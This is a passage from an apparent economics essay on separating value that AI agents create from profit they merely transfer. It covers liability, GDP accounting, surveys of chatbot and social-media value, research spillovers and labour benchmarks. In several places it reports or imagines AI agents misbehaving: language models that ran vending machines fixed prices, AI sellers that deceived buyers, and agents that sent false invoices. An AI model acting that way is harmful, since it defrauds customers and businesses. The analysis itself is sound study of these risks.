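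Perhaps the profit reward doesn't need changing. Businesses that pursue profit make a great deal that others want, and law and markets already make them pay for much of the harm they do. A seller of faulty goods has to give refunds and loses customers, and members of a price-fixing cartel risk fines. If owners are liable for what their agents do, these costs come out of the agents' profits, and training on profit will teach the agents to avoid them. In the arithmetic market, fines for wrong answers were enough to make agents careful without being told to be.

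Competition may help users even when no company's AI system is aligned with their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that users can sometimes do as well with several differently biased systems as with one that fully shares their aims. Roughly, this requires some weighted mixture of the systems' aims to be close to the user's. If one travel assistant favours one airline and another favours its rival, a traveller can learn a lot by consulting both. Consulting several assistants wouldn't help if they all earned a commission and aimed to make the traveller spend more.

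Markets also depend on buyers who punish bad sellers, and AI shoppers may not do so. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies sellers who know more than their customers about what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest AI sellers, because the AI customers didn't enforce honesty. Yang and colleagues had four language models act as buyers and choose between an honest listing and one for the same product with a single invented feature. Each model chose the dishonest listing at least 80% of the time. AI shoppers that checked reviews and demanded refunds might do much better, perhaps even better than busy people.

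The law does little to prevent transfers that are legal, such as winning customers from an equally good shop. It is also less effective against fraud carried out at high speed. Suppose a fraudster sends 20 false invoices a day for $100 each, 3% of recipients pay, and the authorities stop the scheme after a month. The fraudster takes $1,800. An AI agent that sends 2,000 a day takes $180,000 in the same month. A $50,000 fine would deter the first fraudster even if the chance of getting caught were only one in ten, but the agent's owner would still make $130,000 after paying it.

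Fines that grow with the harm would solve part of this problem. If the owner always had to repay twice what the agent took, sending more invoices would only increase the owner's loss. But the owner may have spent the money by the time the fine is due, or may never have had enough to pay for the damage. Banks and email companies can act faster than courts, but email providers had already blocked the agent when it sent its 50 unsolicited invoices.

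Even if courts are perfectly fair, a penalty can't affect what an agent learns if it arrives after the training process has calculated the reward. For example, if each training run covers one simulated year and lawsuits take two, the penalties come too late to affect learning, however large they are. A human manager may avoid a profitable fraud because they expect to be sued, but an agent wouldn't learn that caution from this reward.

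Developers could deduct expected claims from the agent's reward at the time of each sale, much as an insurer sets money aside. If one sale in ten is likely to lead to a $500 claim, they would lower the reward for every sale by $50. The agent would still profit from any kind of sale whose risks the developers had underestimated. The developers could correct their estimates as actual claims came in, but they might need two years to discover a mistake, and by then copies of the agent could be running thousands of businesses.

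## What does GDP record when AI agents earn money?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of how much an economy produces, and many people use it to judge whether AI is making countries richer. Statisticians count the value that businesses add when they produce goods and services, so much of what AI agents earn never enters GDP. They would count the sale of a funeral programme but not a profit on shares, and they would try to exclude payments on invoices for work nobody had done.

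This makes GDP better than profit at excluding transfers. But GDP leaves out most of what customers gain, and it includes some output that makes nobody better off.

### What counts as production

Suppose a miller grows wheat and sells the flour for $40 to a baker, who turns it into bread that households buy for $100. The miller adds $40 of value and the baker adds $60, so GDP is $100. This equals household spending on bread, the final product. Flour is an intermediate product that the baker uses up, and its value is already in the price of the bread, so counting it again would give $140. The two businesses' wages and profits also total $100, because every dollar spent on bread becomes somebody's income (ignoring taxes).

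If the baker now pays $10 for an AI agent that plans deliveries, GDP stays at $100 unless the baker also sells more bread. Extra interest on a bakery's loan doesn't raise GDP for the same reason.

GDP includes only activities inside what statisticians call the production boundary. Theft falls outside it because the victim hasn't agreed to exchange anything. A gift is also excluded because it only moves income from one person to another. When a house rises in price by $50,000, the owner has a holding gain, which is excluded because nobody has produced anything. The estate agent's fee for selling the house does count. The international guidelines also include illegal goods that buyers willingly pay for, such as drugs, though the American accounts leave them out.

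Nominal GDP is measured in current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so if the same loaves sell for $100 one year and $110 the next, nominal GDP rises by $10 and real GDP doesn't change. Statisticians are also supposed to adjust for quality. If an AI system becomes twice as useful and a subscription still costs $20, that should count as more output at the same price, but it is hard to say how much more.

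### Six agents in the accounts

Suppose five AI agents each bring their owners $100, and a sixth earns nothing. The agents' running costs are too small to matter. People pay for anything extra out of their savings, so their other spending doesn't change.

| What the agent does | Nominal GDP | Real GDP | Total surplus | Accounting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells households software that is worth $150 to them | +$100 | +$100 | +$150 | Household purchases are final spending |
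| Buys shares an hour before good news and sells them for $100 more | $0 | $0 | $0 | Holding gains aren't production |
| Sells a drinks company advertising that only takes customers from an identical rival | $0 | $0 | $0 | Advertising is an intermediate service |
| Joins a cartel that charges households $1 more on 100 bottles | +$100 | $0 | $0 | Real GDP excludes price rises |
| Sends a business a false invoice, which it pays | $0 | $0 | $0 | Fraud is not an exchange |
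| Gives away a tool that is worth $100 to its users | $0 | $0 | +$100 | Nobody pays, so there is no price to record |

All four transfers leave real GDP unchanged, as they should, although each agent's owner has $100 more. GDP understates the value created by the other two agents. The software adds $50 less to GDP than to total surplus, and the free tool adds nothing to GDP.

Small changes in how the money is paid can alter these results. If the share-trading agent worked for customers and charged them $100 in fees, households would be buying a financial service, and nominal and real GDP would both rise by $100, even though its trades would be no more useful to anyone else. If a household paid the false invoice and the fraudster reported the money as business income, statisticians might mistake the fraud for the sale of a service.

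The rule on advertising may also be changing. A 2024 United Nations background paper on revising the international guidelines discusses treating marketing assets, such as brands, as things that businesses produce. A campaign that builds a lasting brand could then count as investment, which is part of final spending. If the $100 that only moved customers between identical drinks companies counted this way, it would raise GDP by $100.

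Cartels usually reduce sales as well as raise prices. In the earlier vending-machine example, the cartel raised the price of water from $1.75 to $2.15, and sales fell from 120 bottles a day to 100. Customers' spending rose from $210 to $215, so nominal GDP rose by $5 a day. The 20 bottles no longer sold were worth $35 at the old price, so real GDP fell by $35. Total surplus fell by $9, less than real GDP, because the sellers no longer used $30 of supplies. If the people who made those supplies produced $30 of something else, real GDP would fall by $5. The other $4 of the loss is consumer surplus, which GDP doesn't include.

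A free tool can reduce GDP. If people used to pay $30 for a translation program and now use a better free one, GDP no longer includes that $30, even though their translations have improved.

### Products that users wish did not exist

Activities that make people worse off can raise GDP. A car accident, for instance, leads to spending on repairs, and an oil spill leads to spending on cleanup. There is good evidence that social media can also make people worse off while raising GDP, even though people choose to use it.

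*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students were told that the researchers would later draw a sum at random and make a real offer to those whose answers suggested they would accept it, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, leave the platform.

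| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| A user leaves while others are asked to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves: average user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part leaves: average including non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

On these averages, a TikTok user who left alone would be $79 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Using TikTok recovers $55 of that loss, so it makes sense for each student to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Those who wished a platform would go but kept using it most often gave fear of missing out as their reason. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of students wanted to live without.

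The results for TikTok are less clear than the averages suggest. Although 60% of its users put a negative value on having it on campus, only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. College students also have unusually close contact with each other, so people outside college may feel less pressure to join.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used earlier figures from this experiment to show how new, harmful uses of AI could raise GDP and lower welfare. He called it an extremely preliminary attempt, and it is more useful as a method than as a forecast. It has three steps:

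1. **Harm per dollar.** In the earlier figures, the average user would need $53 a month to leave a platform alone, and would pay $19 to have everyone leave. If the platform managed to collect the full $53 from each user, every dollar of revenue would come with 36 cents of harm.
2. **Revenue.** Acemoglu added up the revenue of five social media and advertising companies, spending on computer security, and a guess at what attackers spend. The total came to about 2% of American GDP.
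3. **Total harm.** Multiplying 2% by 0.36 gives a loss worth 0.72% of GDP. (The published paper prints 0.072%, but the decimal point is in the wrong place.)

Applying the same steps to the later figures in the table above gives 29 cents of harm per dollar and a loss of about 0.6% of GDP. The harm per dollar is larger if platforms collect less than users would pay. For example, a platform that earned $10 a month from each user while doing $19 of harm would do $1.90 of harm per dollar earned.

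The revenue figure is probably much too high, because more than half of it is the entire revenue of Alphabet, Google's owner, including sales outside the United States and advertising beside ordinary searches. Acemoglu warned that only a fraction of advertising revenue comes from manipulation. The method also applies a ratio measured on TikTok and Instagram to spending on computer security, which has little in common with them.

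Acemoglu suggested that simply counting the revenue might lead someone to conclude that these activities add 2% to GDP. But businesses buy most advertising, so statisticians would treat it as an intermediate service, as in the table of agents, unless the buyers were abroad. These activities could therefore do a lot of damage to users even if GDP hardly rose.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI will do the same kind of harm as social media, and that he estimates the effect of harmful new tasks but not of useful ones. Both criticisms are fair, though he also wrote that useful new tasks could make the effects of AI much more positive, and he left the 0.72% out of his main estimates. Anyone applying the method to AI agents would need to measure the harm per dollar for each kind of agent, including those whose customers are glad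 they exist.

### Buying AI to answer other people's AI

Companies buy computer security to keep what they already have, and they may soon buy many AI agents for the same reason. How such defensive spending affects GDP depends largely on who does it.

Suppose companies start using AI voices to make nuisance calls in a town, and 1,000 households each pay $50 a year for an AI agent that screens them. Statisticians add $50,000 to household spending, and real GDP rises by the same amount. At best, residents get back the quiet they had before the calls started. If the screening also costs $50,000 a year to provide, total surplus is $50,000 lower than it would be without the calls.

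When a business buys call screening, its spending doesn't add to GDP, because the screening is used up in producing something else. When a government buys it, GDP usually rises, because statisticians value most public services by what they cost. In the subsidy contest, two firms used AI to send an official a hundred times as much analysis. If the official's department spent $200,000 on an AI system to read it, measured government output would rise by $200,000, even though taxpayers would get the same decision as before.

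The effect on GDP also depends on the type of contract. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft chapter on digitalisation for the new international guidelines, treats a software licence lasting more than a year as an asset, so buying one counts as investment. It treats cloud computing, in which customers pay for what they use on someone else's computers, mainly as an intermediate service. A business therefore raises GDP by $100 if it spends that amount on a two-year licence for a program that detects false invoices, but not if it spends it on an online service with the same features.

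It would be difficult to remove defensive spending from GDP, because people buy many things to prevent something worse. Heating protects them from the cold, and doctors treat their illnesses. The screening agent is also useful once the nuisance calls have started, and it may be worth more than $50. A fair measure of the damage would compare the town that has both the calls and the screening with one that has neither, but statisticians only record what happens in the actual economy.

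### What free AI is worth to its users

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them. Some economists are trying to measure the value of such products using GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), an alternative to GDP that includes consumer surplus.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus from a survey of about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person a single question: would you give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in exchange for a certain sum? They chose the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount shows how many value the tools more highly than that, and from these shares the researchers calculated an average value of $124.50 a month. They then multiplied:

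**yearly consumer surplus = average value per month × number of users × 12**

With 115 million users, this gives $172 billion a year. *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that Nguyen, one of the researchers, keeps up to date, gives a more recent estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. The $67 billion rise over the year equals roughly 0.2% of American GDP, so including it would noticeably raise the growth rate.

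A small group of users who value AI highly accounts for much of this total. Half the users in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents turned down even $500. If 12% of all users value the tools at $500 or more, they contribute at least $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be higher, because the survey offered no more than $500 and values above that were counted as $500. But nobody in the survey had to give up AI, so some people who refused $500 might accept it if they were offered the cash. In the social media experiment, students knew they might have to leave TikTok.

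Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work. If a consultant values a chatbot because it helps her finish reports faster, the extra reports are already in GDP, and adding her full $124.50 to GDP would count part of the benefit twice. In other ways the estimate is too low, because it covers only people aged 18 to 64 and respondents may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and other products.

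The survey question also has the same weakness as asking students how much they would need to be paid to quit TikTok while everyone else stays on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard measures of consumer surplus take other people's use of a product as given. A jobseeker might refuse $200 to give up AI for a month because every other applicant has it, yet be happy for all applicants, themselves included, to lose it. In the subsidy contest, each firm would have paid up to $240,000 for AI that its rival already had, though the two firms gained nothing from both having it.

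People also use AI to understand a diagnosis, fix a boiler or learn Spanish, and the benefit then hardly depends on who else has it. In the survey, 83% of respondents used AI to look for information, so a trap like TikTok's seems unlikely to account for most of the $183 billion. Researchers could check by asking people how much they would need to be paid to lose access at the same time as everyone else in their profession.

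The estimate leaves out what AI companies earn, so it does not measure how much of the value they keep. The draft United Nations chapter proposes recording the free services of online platforms in a separate, extended account, which would leave GDP unchanged.

### How statisticians record AI

The System of National Accounts, the international guidelines for calculating GDP, has previously expanded what it counts as production. Its 1993 version began treating computer software as an asset that businesses produce (van de Ven, 2022). The 2025 version does the same for data, and asks countries to report AI separately as a special type of software.

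When a business buys an AI system that it will use for years, statisticians record the price as investment. Many companies build their own systems, which have no price, so statisticians use the cost of building them instead (Strassner, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*). Suppose two companies each spend $1 million building an AI agent, one to plan nurses' shifts and the other to file weak insurance claims. Each agent adds $1 million to investment.

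Valuing AI at cost will become more awkward as AI takes over the programming. If agents cut the cost of building a system from $1 million to $100,000, measured investment falls by 90% even though the system is just as good. Statisticians can correct real GDP if they know that the price of such systems has also fallen by 90%, but prices are hard to find for things nobody sells. Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count* lists the value of AI-related investments and changes in quality among the main things that official statistics still don't measure well.

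A system may also improve as people use it. Under the draft chapter, statisticians don't record this learning as investment, because it costs so little, but they may assume that the system will last longer. The chapter also doesn't treat people as producing anything when they agree to let a website collect their data. If a company pays them for permission, they receive income, but the payment doesn't raise GDP.

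Counting data as an asset will make economies look larger. Companies have always spent money on collecting data, but statisticians treated most of this spending as an ordinary running cost. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, an experimental study from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), finds that counting the data companies produce for themselves as investment would have raised average American growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. The new definition would not have given people any more goods or services.

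### Reading the figures for the third quarter of 2026

American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous three months, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy therefore grew by about 1.1% in the quarter. In current prices, the annual rate was 6.2%. Accelerating investment contributed most to the faster growth.

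Building a data centre adds to GDP before its computers are used, and it adds the same amount whether or not they later do anything useful, so these figures don't show what AI can do. GDP also includes only the part of the work done in the country. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract $70 million for imports, and GDP rises by $30 million.

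Productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, is a better measure of the effects of using AI. But productivity growth of 2% wouldn't prove that AI had little effect, because growth might have been only 1% without it. Productivity also leaves out any benefit people get from using free chatbots at home.

Economists have had trouble with these figures before. Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI was raising American productivity. He pointed to growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, while statisticians had cut their estimate of job growth, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) now puts growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.2%. Alex Imas also saw signs of AI in the data, in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on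 productivity?* They may still be right, since one quarter's growth, weak or strong, doesn't settle the matter. The BEA first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, and its next revision is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

Income figures show who received the money. Gross domestic income, which is GDP added up from incomes, grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation. The BEA also reports that companies' profits from current production were $206 billion higher than in the second quarter. These two figures don't show workers' share of income, which falls when their pay grows more slowly than total income.

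We would expect workers' share of income to fall if AI agents did more of the work and their owners kept the proceeds. But profits would also rise at workers' expense if agents helped employers drive down wages, or at customers' expense if they helped sellers fix prices. Gross income also includes the money businesses need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips don't last long. As companies own more chips, workers' share of gross income can fall even if owners have no more left to spend. The total doesn't separate these explanations, and the accounts don't list AI agents' earnings separately.

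### "Agentic GDP"

Some cryptocurrency platforms publish their own GDP figures. Virtuals Protocol, where people launch AI agents and trade shares in them, reports about $478 million of "agentic GDP", according to *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* (Sawinyh, 2026). That figure includes both services agents provide and transactions they initiate.

Total sales can be much larger than the value added. Suppose a research agent sells notes for $20 to a writing agent, which sells an article for $50 to a design agent, which sells a finished brochure to a customer for $100. The sales total $170, but the three agents together added at most $100 of value.

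Trading inflates the total even more. Two agents that sell the same $1,000 of tokens back and forth ten times have initiated $10,000 of transactions and produced nothing. The coffee roasters that each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram would have added $60,000 to the total. The memecoin agents described earlier would have added about $20 million in trades, while GDP would include at most the fees they paid, about $460,000.

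Sawinyh warns that the figure is internal and shouldn't be read as a measure of the wider economy, and wonders whether the agents are just "circulating tokens among themselves". The figure might still show how busy the platform is, as trading volume does for a stock exchange. To estimate value added, Virtuals would have to publish what outside customers paid for services and subtract what the agents bought from other businesses.

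### "Ghost GDP"

"Ghost GDP" is output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the people who used to earn it (*The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, 2026). The term comes from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by James Van Geelen, who founded the analysis firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah (Brady, 2026). The essay, which alarmed investors in February 2026, imagines that AI replaces so many office workers that profits rise while households stop spending. Van Geelen and Shah present this as a scenario, not a prediction.

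Everything counted in GDP is also somebody's income, so strictly speaking, GDP can't include output that reaches nobody. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $60,000 a year with an AI agent that costs $10,000 a year, and sells as much as before. Its profit rises by $50,000, and the AI company receives the other $10,000. GDP doesn't change, but the $60,000 now goes to the owners and staff of the two companies. Many of those owners are households too, including people with pensions invested in shares.

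The concern about spending is more serious. If the worker spent $57,000 of the $60,000 and the new recipients spend only $24,000 of it, household spending falls by $33,000. Somebody else has to buy $33,000 more, or companies will be left with goods they can't sell. Unsold goods count as investment in inventories, so the shortage of demand doesn't lower GDP at first, but it does soon afterwards, when companies cut production.

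GDP could keep growing if companies spent their profits on data centres, or if the government or foreign customers bought more. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's reply that the essay ignores basic macroeconomics. Prices and interest rates might also fall, which would encourage people to spend. But none of this guarantees that the replaced worker finds another job at $60,000, and GDP can grow for years while many households get poorer.

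Profits can also leave the country. If foreigners owned both companies in the example, the country's GDP would still include the full amount, but residents might receive little of it. Statisticians record this in gross national income, which subtracts income paid to foreign owners and adds what residents earn abroad. If a country's businesses rent their AI agents from foreign companies, the fees are an import and don't count toward its GDP.

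## How could one estimate the created part of an agent's profit?

Neither an agent's bank balance nor GDP measures how much better or worse off the agent leaves everyone else, so finding out requires estimating the missing terms in the surplus identity. For decades, economists have estimated these terms for inventions, new firms and whole professions. But most of their methods produce averages, and an average for inventors or lawyers may be far from the correct figure for one AI agent.

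### Inventions that others copy

A firm's profit from a useful invention leaves out the gains to rivals who copy it and customers who pay less. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus tried to measure these gains by comparing productivity with profits in American business between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. They captured about 7% at first, and this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year. So if a new method saves $100 a year forever, its inventor earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $35 in total, while others keep saving money every year.

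If innovators keep 2.2% of the value they create, they create about $45 of value for every dollar of profit. Multiplying an AI agent's profit by 45 would be a mistake, because the figure applies only to profit from innovation and one would already have to know that the agent earned its money that way. Nordhaus also in effect credited innovators with all productivity growth, including improvements that workers picked up on the job.

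Inventions can also hurt other firms by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated this harm from the benefits of shared knowledge. They treated firms as close in technology if they patented in the same fields, and as close in products if they sold in the same industries. A simple version of the measure is

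**closeness of two firms = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)**

Here *a* and *b* are the two firms' shares of patents in a given field, and Σ sums over all fields. Suppose half of a carmaker's patents are for batteries and half for motors, while all of a phone maker's are for batteries. Their closeness in technology is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. Using shares of sales instead of patents, the same formula gives zero, because one firm sells only cars and the other only phones. The phone maker's battery research could therefore help the carmaker without taking any of its sales.

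Bloom and colleagues studied how American firms fared when firms close to them did more research. They used changes in tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons that have little to do with a firm's prospects. They found that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the harm from lost sales, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

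*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It estimated a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm. Roughly speaking, an extra $100 of research raised yearly output by $57.70, of which the firm that paid got $13.60. The gap is much smaller than Nordhaus found, partly because the method counts firms' sales and so leaves out consumer surplus.

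The estimates are also less reliable than they look. When Lucking and colleagues used only differences in research caused by tax credits, the estimated benefit of related research to a firm's market value shrank by two thirds, though the effect on productivity held up. The method also requires patents and research budgets, which few businesses run by AI agents will have. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefited others less, because small firms tend to work in technical niches. I expect the same of many AI-run businesses.

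Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided tracing knowledge from firm to firm. They imagined that a country stopped all research for one year and then carried on exactly as before. It would save a year's research spending, but would reach every later level of income a year late. This gives

**benefit per dollar of research = (yearly growth / discount rate) / research spending as a share of GDP**

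American income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research costs about 2.7% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 1.8% rise in income is worth 36% of a year's GDP today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average of $13.30 in benefits per dollar of research.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, at once | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
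| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Growth also requires new buildings and equipment | $4.00 to $5.30 |

Jones and Summers found it hard to get the figure below $4 even with very conservative assumptions, while counting better health and benefits to other countries could raise it above $20. Their method has the advantage of including failed projects, which case studies of famous inventions leave out. It also nets out sales that one firm takes from another, since these don't raise total income. But it doesn't show which research is worth paying for. If a company reports both drug testing and testing the colour of a "buy" button as research, the method assigns the same $13.30 to each dollar spent on either.

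### Sales taken from rivals

Most AI agents that earn money will sell something ordinary, so the main question is often how many of their sales would have happened anyway. Mankiw and Whinston's result about new firms suggests a rough calculation. It works when the newcomer sells the same product as its rivals and hardly affects the price:

**newcomer's contribution = its profit − rivals' lost sales × what rivals earn on each sale**

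Suppose an agent sells 500 phone cases a month at a total profit of $1,000, and rivals earn $4 on each case before fixed costs. If 200 of the agent's sales would otherwise have gone to rivals, the rivals lose $800, and the created part of the agent's profit is $200. If 300 would have, the rivals lose $1,200, which is $200 more than the agent makes. A fairly small error in estimating the number of diverted sales can therefore make a useful business look harmful.

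*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was an early attempt to do this with real data. The researchers compared 135 American cities to see how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations. They estimated stations' costs by assuming that new stations open until the next one would lose money. One could compare towns with different numbers of AI sellers in the same way. A weakness of the radio study is that listeners pay nothing, so a station's revenue doesn't show how much they enjoy having more choice.

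Too many sellers may do less damage when set-up costs are low. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter instead of three, and the loss is 7.8% of the most the market could be worth. In another, with lower set-up costs, twenty-six enter instead of eight, but the loss is only 3.8%. The loss approaches zero as set-up costs do, provided that competition pushes prices down towards cost. This is encouraging for AI agents, which can often start a business for very little money.

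If the sellers run a cartel, however, new firms keep entering until set-up costs use up all the cartel's profit. The loss then approaches 50% of what the market could be worth, even when each firm costs almost nothing to set up. Several of the models that ran vending machines agreed to fix prices, so one can't assume that cheap entry is harmless.

### Estimates by occupation

An agent that does a lawyer's work may affect other people much as lawyers do. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) collects estimates of how much each profession adds to or takes from everyone else's income, and divides them by what the profession earns.

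| Profession | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Profession's share of all income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | −1.4% | 4.3% | −$0.33 |
| Law | −0.2% | 2.1% | −$0.10 |
| Engineering | +0.6% | 3.9% | +$0.15 |
| Teaching | +7.3% | 3.2% | +$2.28 |
| Research | +16.7% | 1.8% | +$9.28 |

Adding the dollar itself approximates the value created per dollar of profit, which ranges from about 0.67 in finance to 10.28 in research. These figures are for the United States in 2005, when people did nearly all of this work.

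Each figure rests on a rather bold step. The figure for finance is what investors paid managers to try to beat the market, minus what tracking the market would have cost. Lockwood and colleagues treated all of this as waste, because share and bond prices had not become better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960. The figures for law and engineering come from Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's comparison of countries, which was already weak evidence. The teaching figure assumes that an extra year of school raises earnings by 10.5%.

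The figure for research, a benefit of $9.28 per dollar earned, depends almost entirely on what Americans would pay for the extra years of life that medical research gave them. Lockwood and colleagues also considered two estimates based on other evidence, which would lower the benefit to about $3.00 or $1.50. They assumed that managers have no effect on others, but another study implies a loss of about 60 cents per dollar earned. They entered zero for doctors and estate agents because they could find no estimate. They describe the whole set of figures as "highly uncertain extrapolations".

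So I trust the order of the professions more than the numbers, though I might not trust even the order for law and engineering. Work within a profession also varies. A lawyer who drafts a clear lease and a lawyer who files hopeless claims both get −$0.10 per dollar, so the average for lawyers is of very little use to the owner of an AI agent that does only one of these jobs.

### What people paid for the same work

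Another approach is to look up what people pay for the work an agent can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, compare three tests of this kind in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, such as animation and product design | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
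| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Origin of the tasks | Clients paid for them | Experts devised them | Experts devised them |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Only the Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients bought, for an average of about $600. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judged its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a new record of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results are from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

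Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but don't think a high score would mean that AI could take over whole jobs. The tasks come with complete instructions, and nobody asks for changes halfway through. People in these occupations would instead spend more of their time planning, handing out work and checking it, as programmers already do.

Multiplying an agent's score by the total price of the projects leaves out the cost of failures. For Fable 5, this method gives 15.8% of roughly $144,000, or about $23,000. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5 had a computing budget of up to $150 for each project. At $600 a project and a 15.8% success rate, an average attempt would bring in about $95. An agent that used its full budget every time would therefore lose money, even before its owner paid somebody to find out which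 work was good enough to sell.

The price of a project also differs from the value an agent creates by doing it. Suppose freelancers charge $600 for a job, and an agent charges $400 and spends $100 on computing. The agent's profit is $300.

| Without the agent | Client's gain | Freelancer's loss | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client hires a freelancer, whose time is worth $500 elsewhere | $200 | $100 | +$400 |
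| The client hires a freelancer, whose time is worth $100 elsewhere | $200 | $500 | $0 |
| The client goes without the work, which is worth $450 to them | $50 | $0 | +$350 |

The task price is $600 in every row, but in the middle row the agent replaces someone who has little else to do, so its whole profit is a transfer. Like Philippon's unit cost of finance, task prices measure only what the work costs, so one still has to estimate what would have happened without it.

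These prices may not last either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing site Upwork, describes how demand for freelance work shifts as people use more AI. If agents can make product animations for $20, the $600 a client once paid will be a poor guide to what another animation is worth.

### Testing the agent itself

Owners, marketplaces and researchers can sometimes test an agent directly, and the most informative test is to remove it. A marketplace could switch the agent off in a randomly chosen half of the towns it serves, then see what customers do and how much rivals sell. Customers who buy the same thing from a rival have lost little. To estimate the loss to those who go without, researchers can offer people money to give up the agent, much as they did with free chatbots. A short test may exaggerate the loss, because rivals need time to start serving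 the agent's customers.

Telling buyers everything the seller knows can show whether the seller's profit depends on buyers' ignorance. For example, a seller of spoiled drinks would soon lose its customers if it had to print the warehouse temperature on every bottle. For a fair comparison, the marketplace could give the information to a random half of buyers. But some buyers will ignore it, and others may reject a good product because a machine made it.

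For contests, one can estimate the created part by asking what would be lost if every rival did half as much. If both sides in a lawsuit wrote half as many pages, the judge might well reach the same decision, whereas people would go hungry if all the bakers in a town baked half as much bread. Courts and funders can test this by setting page limits and then checking whether their decisions get worse, because some of the missing pages may have contained something useful.

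Finally, researchers can add up everyone's surplus in a simulator. They could enter the results of the other tests, then vary the uncertain numbers to find out which ones could change the answer.

### A translator, a claims negotiator and a ticket reseller

Suppose three AI agents each make a profit of $1,000 a month.

The translation agent charges exporters $15 per document and spends $5 on computing. It translates 100 documents a month. When it is unavailable, 40 customers hire a human translator for $60 and the other 60 go without, though they would have paid $35 on average. The agent therefore saves 40 customers $45 each and leaves the other 60 better off by $20 each, for a total of $3,000. The human translators lose 40 jobs, but they can do other work worth $50 in the time each job would have taken, so they lose $10 per job, or $400 in total.

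If every translator put in half the effort, there would be fewer or worse translations, so this isn't a contest for a transfer. Most customers might also still buy if they were told that one document in fifty contains a serious mistake. But if the documents are leaflets for medicines, the mistakes harm patients, who never agreed to the risk. If each of the month's two mistakes did $1,800 of harm, the agent would create no net value.

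The claims negotiator argues with a health insurer on behalf of patients and keeps a quarter of what it wins. In a month it wins $6,000, keeps $1,500 and spends $500 on computing. The insurer pays out the $6,000 and spends another $800 answering the agent. If the patients would otherwise have given up, total surplus falls by $1,300, which is what the two sides spend arguing.

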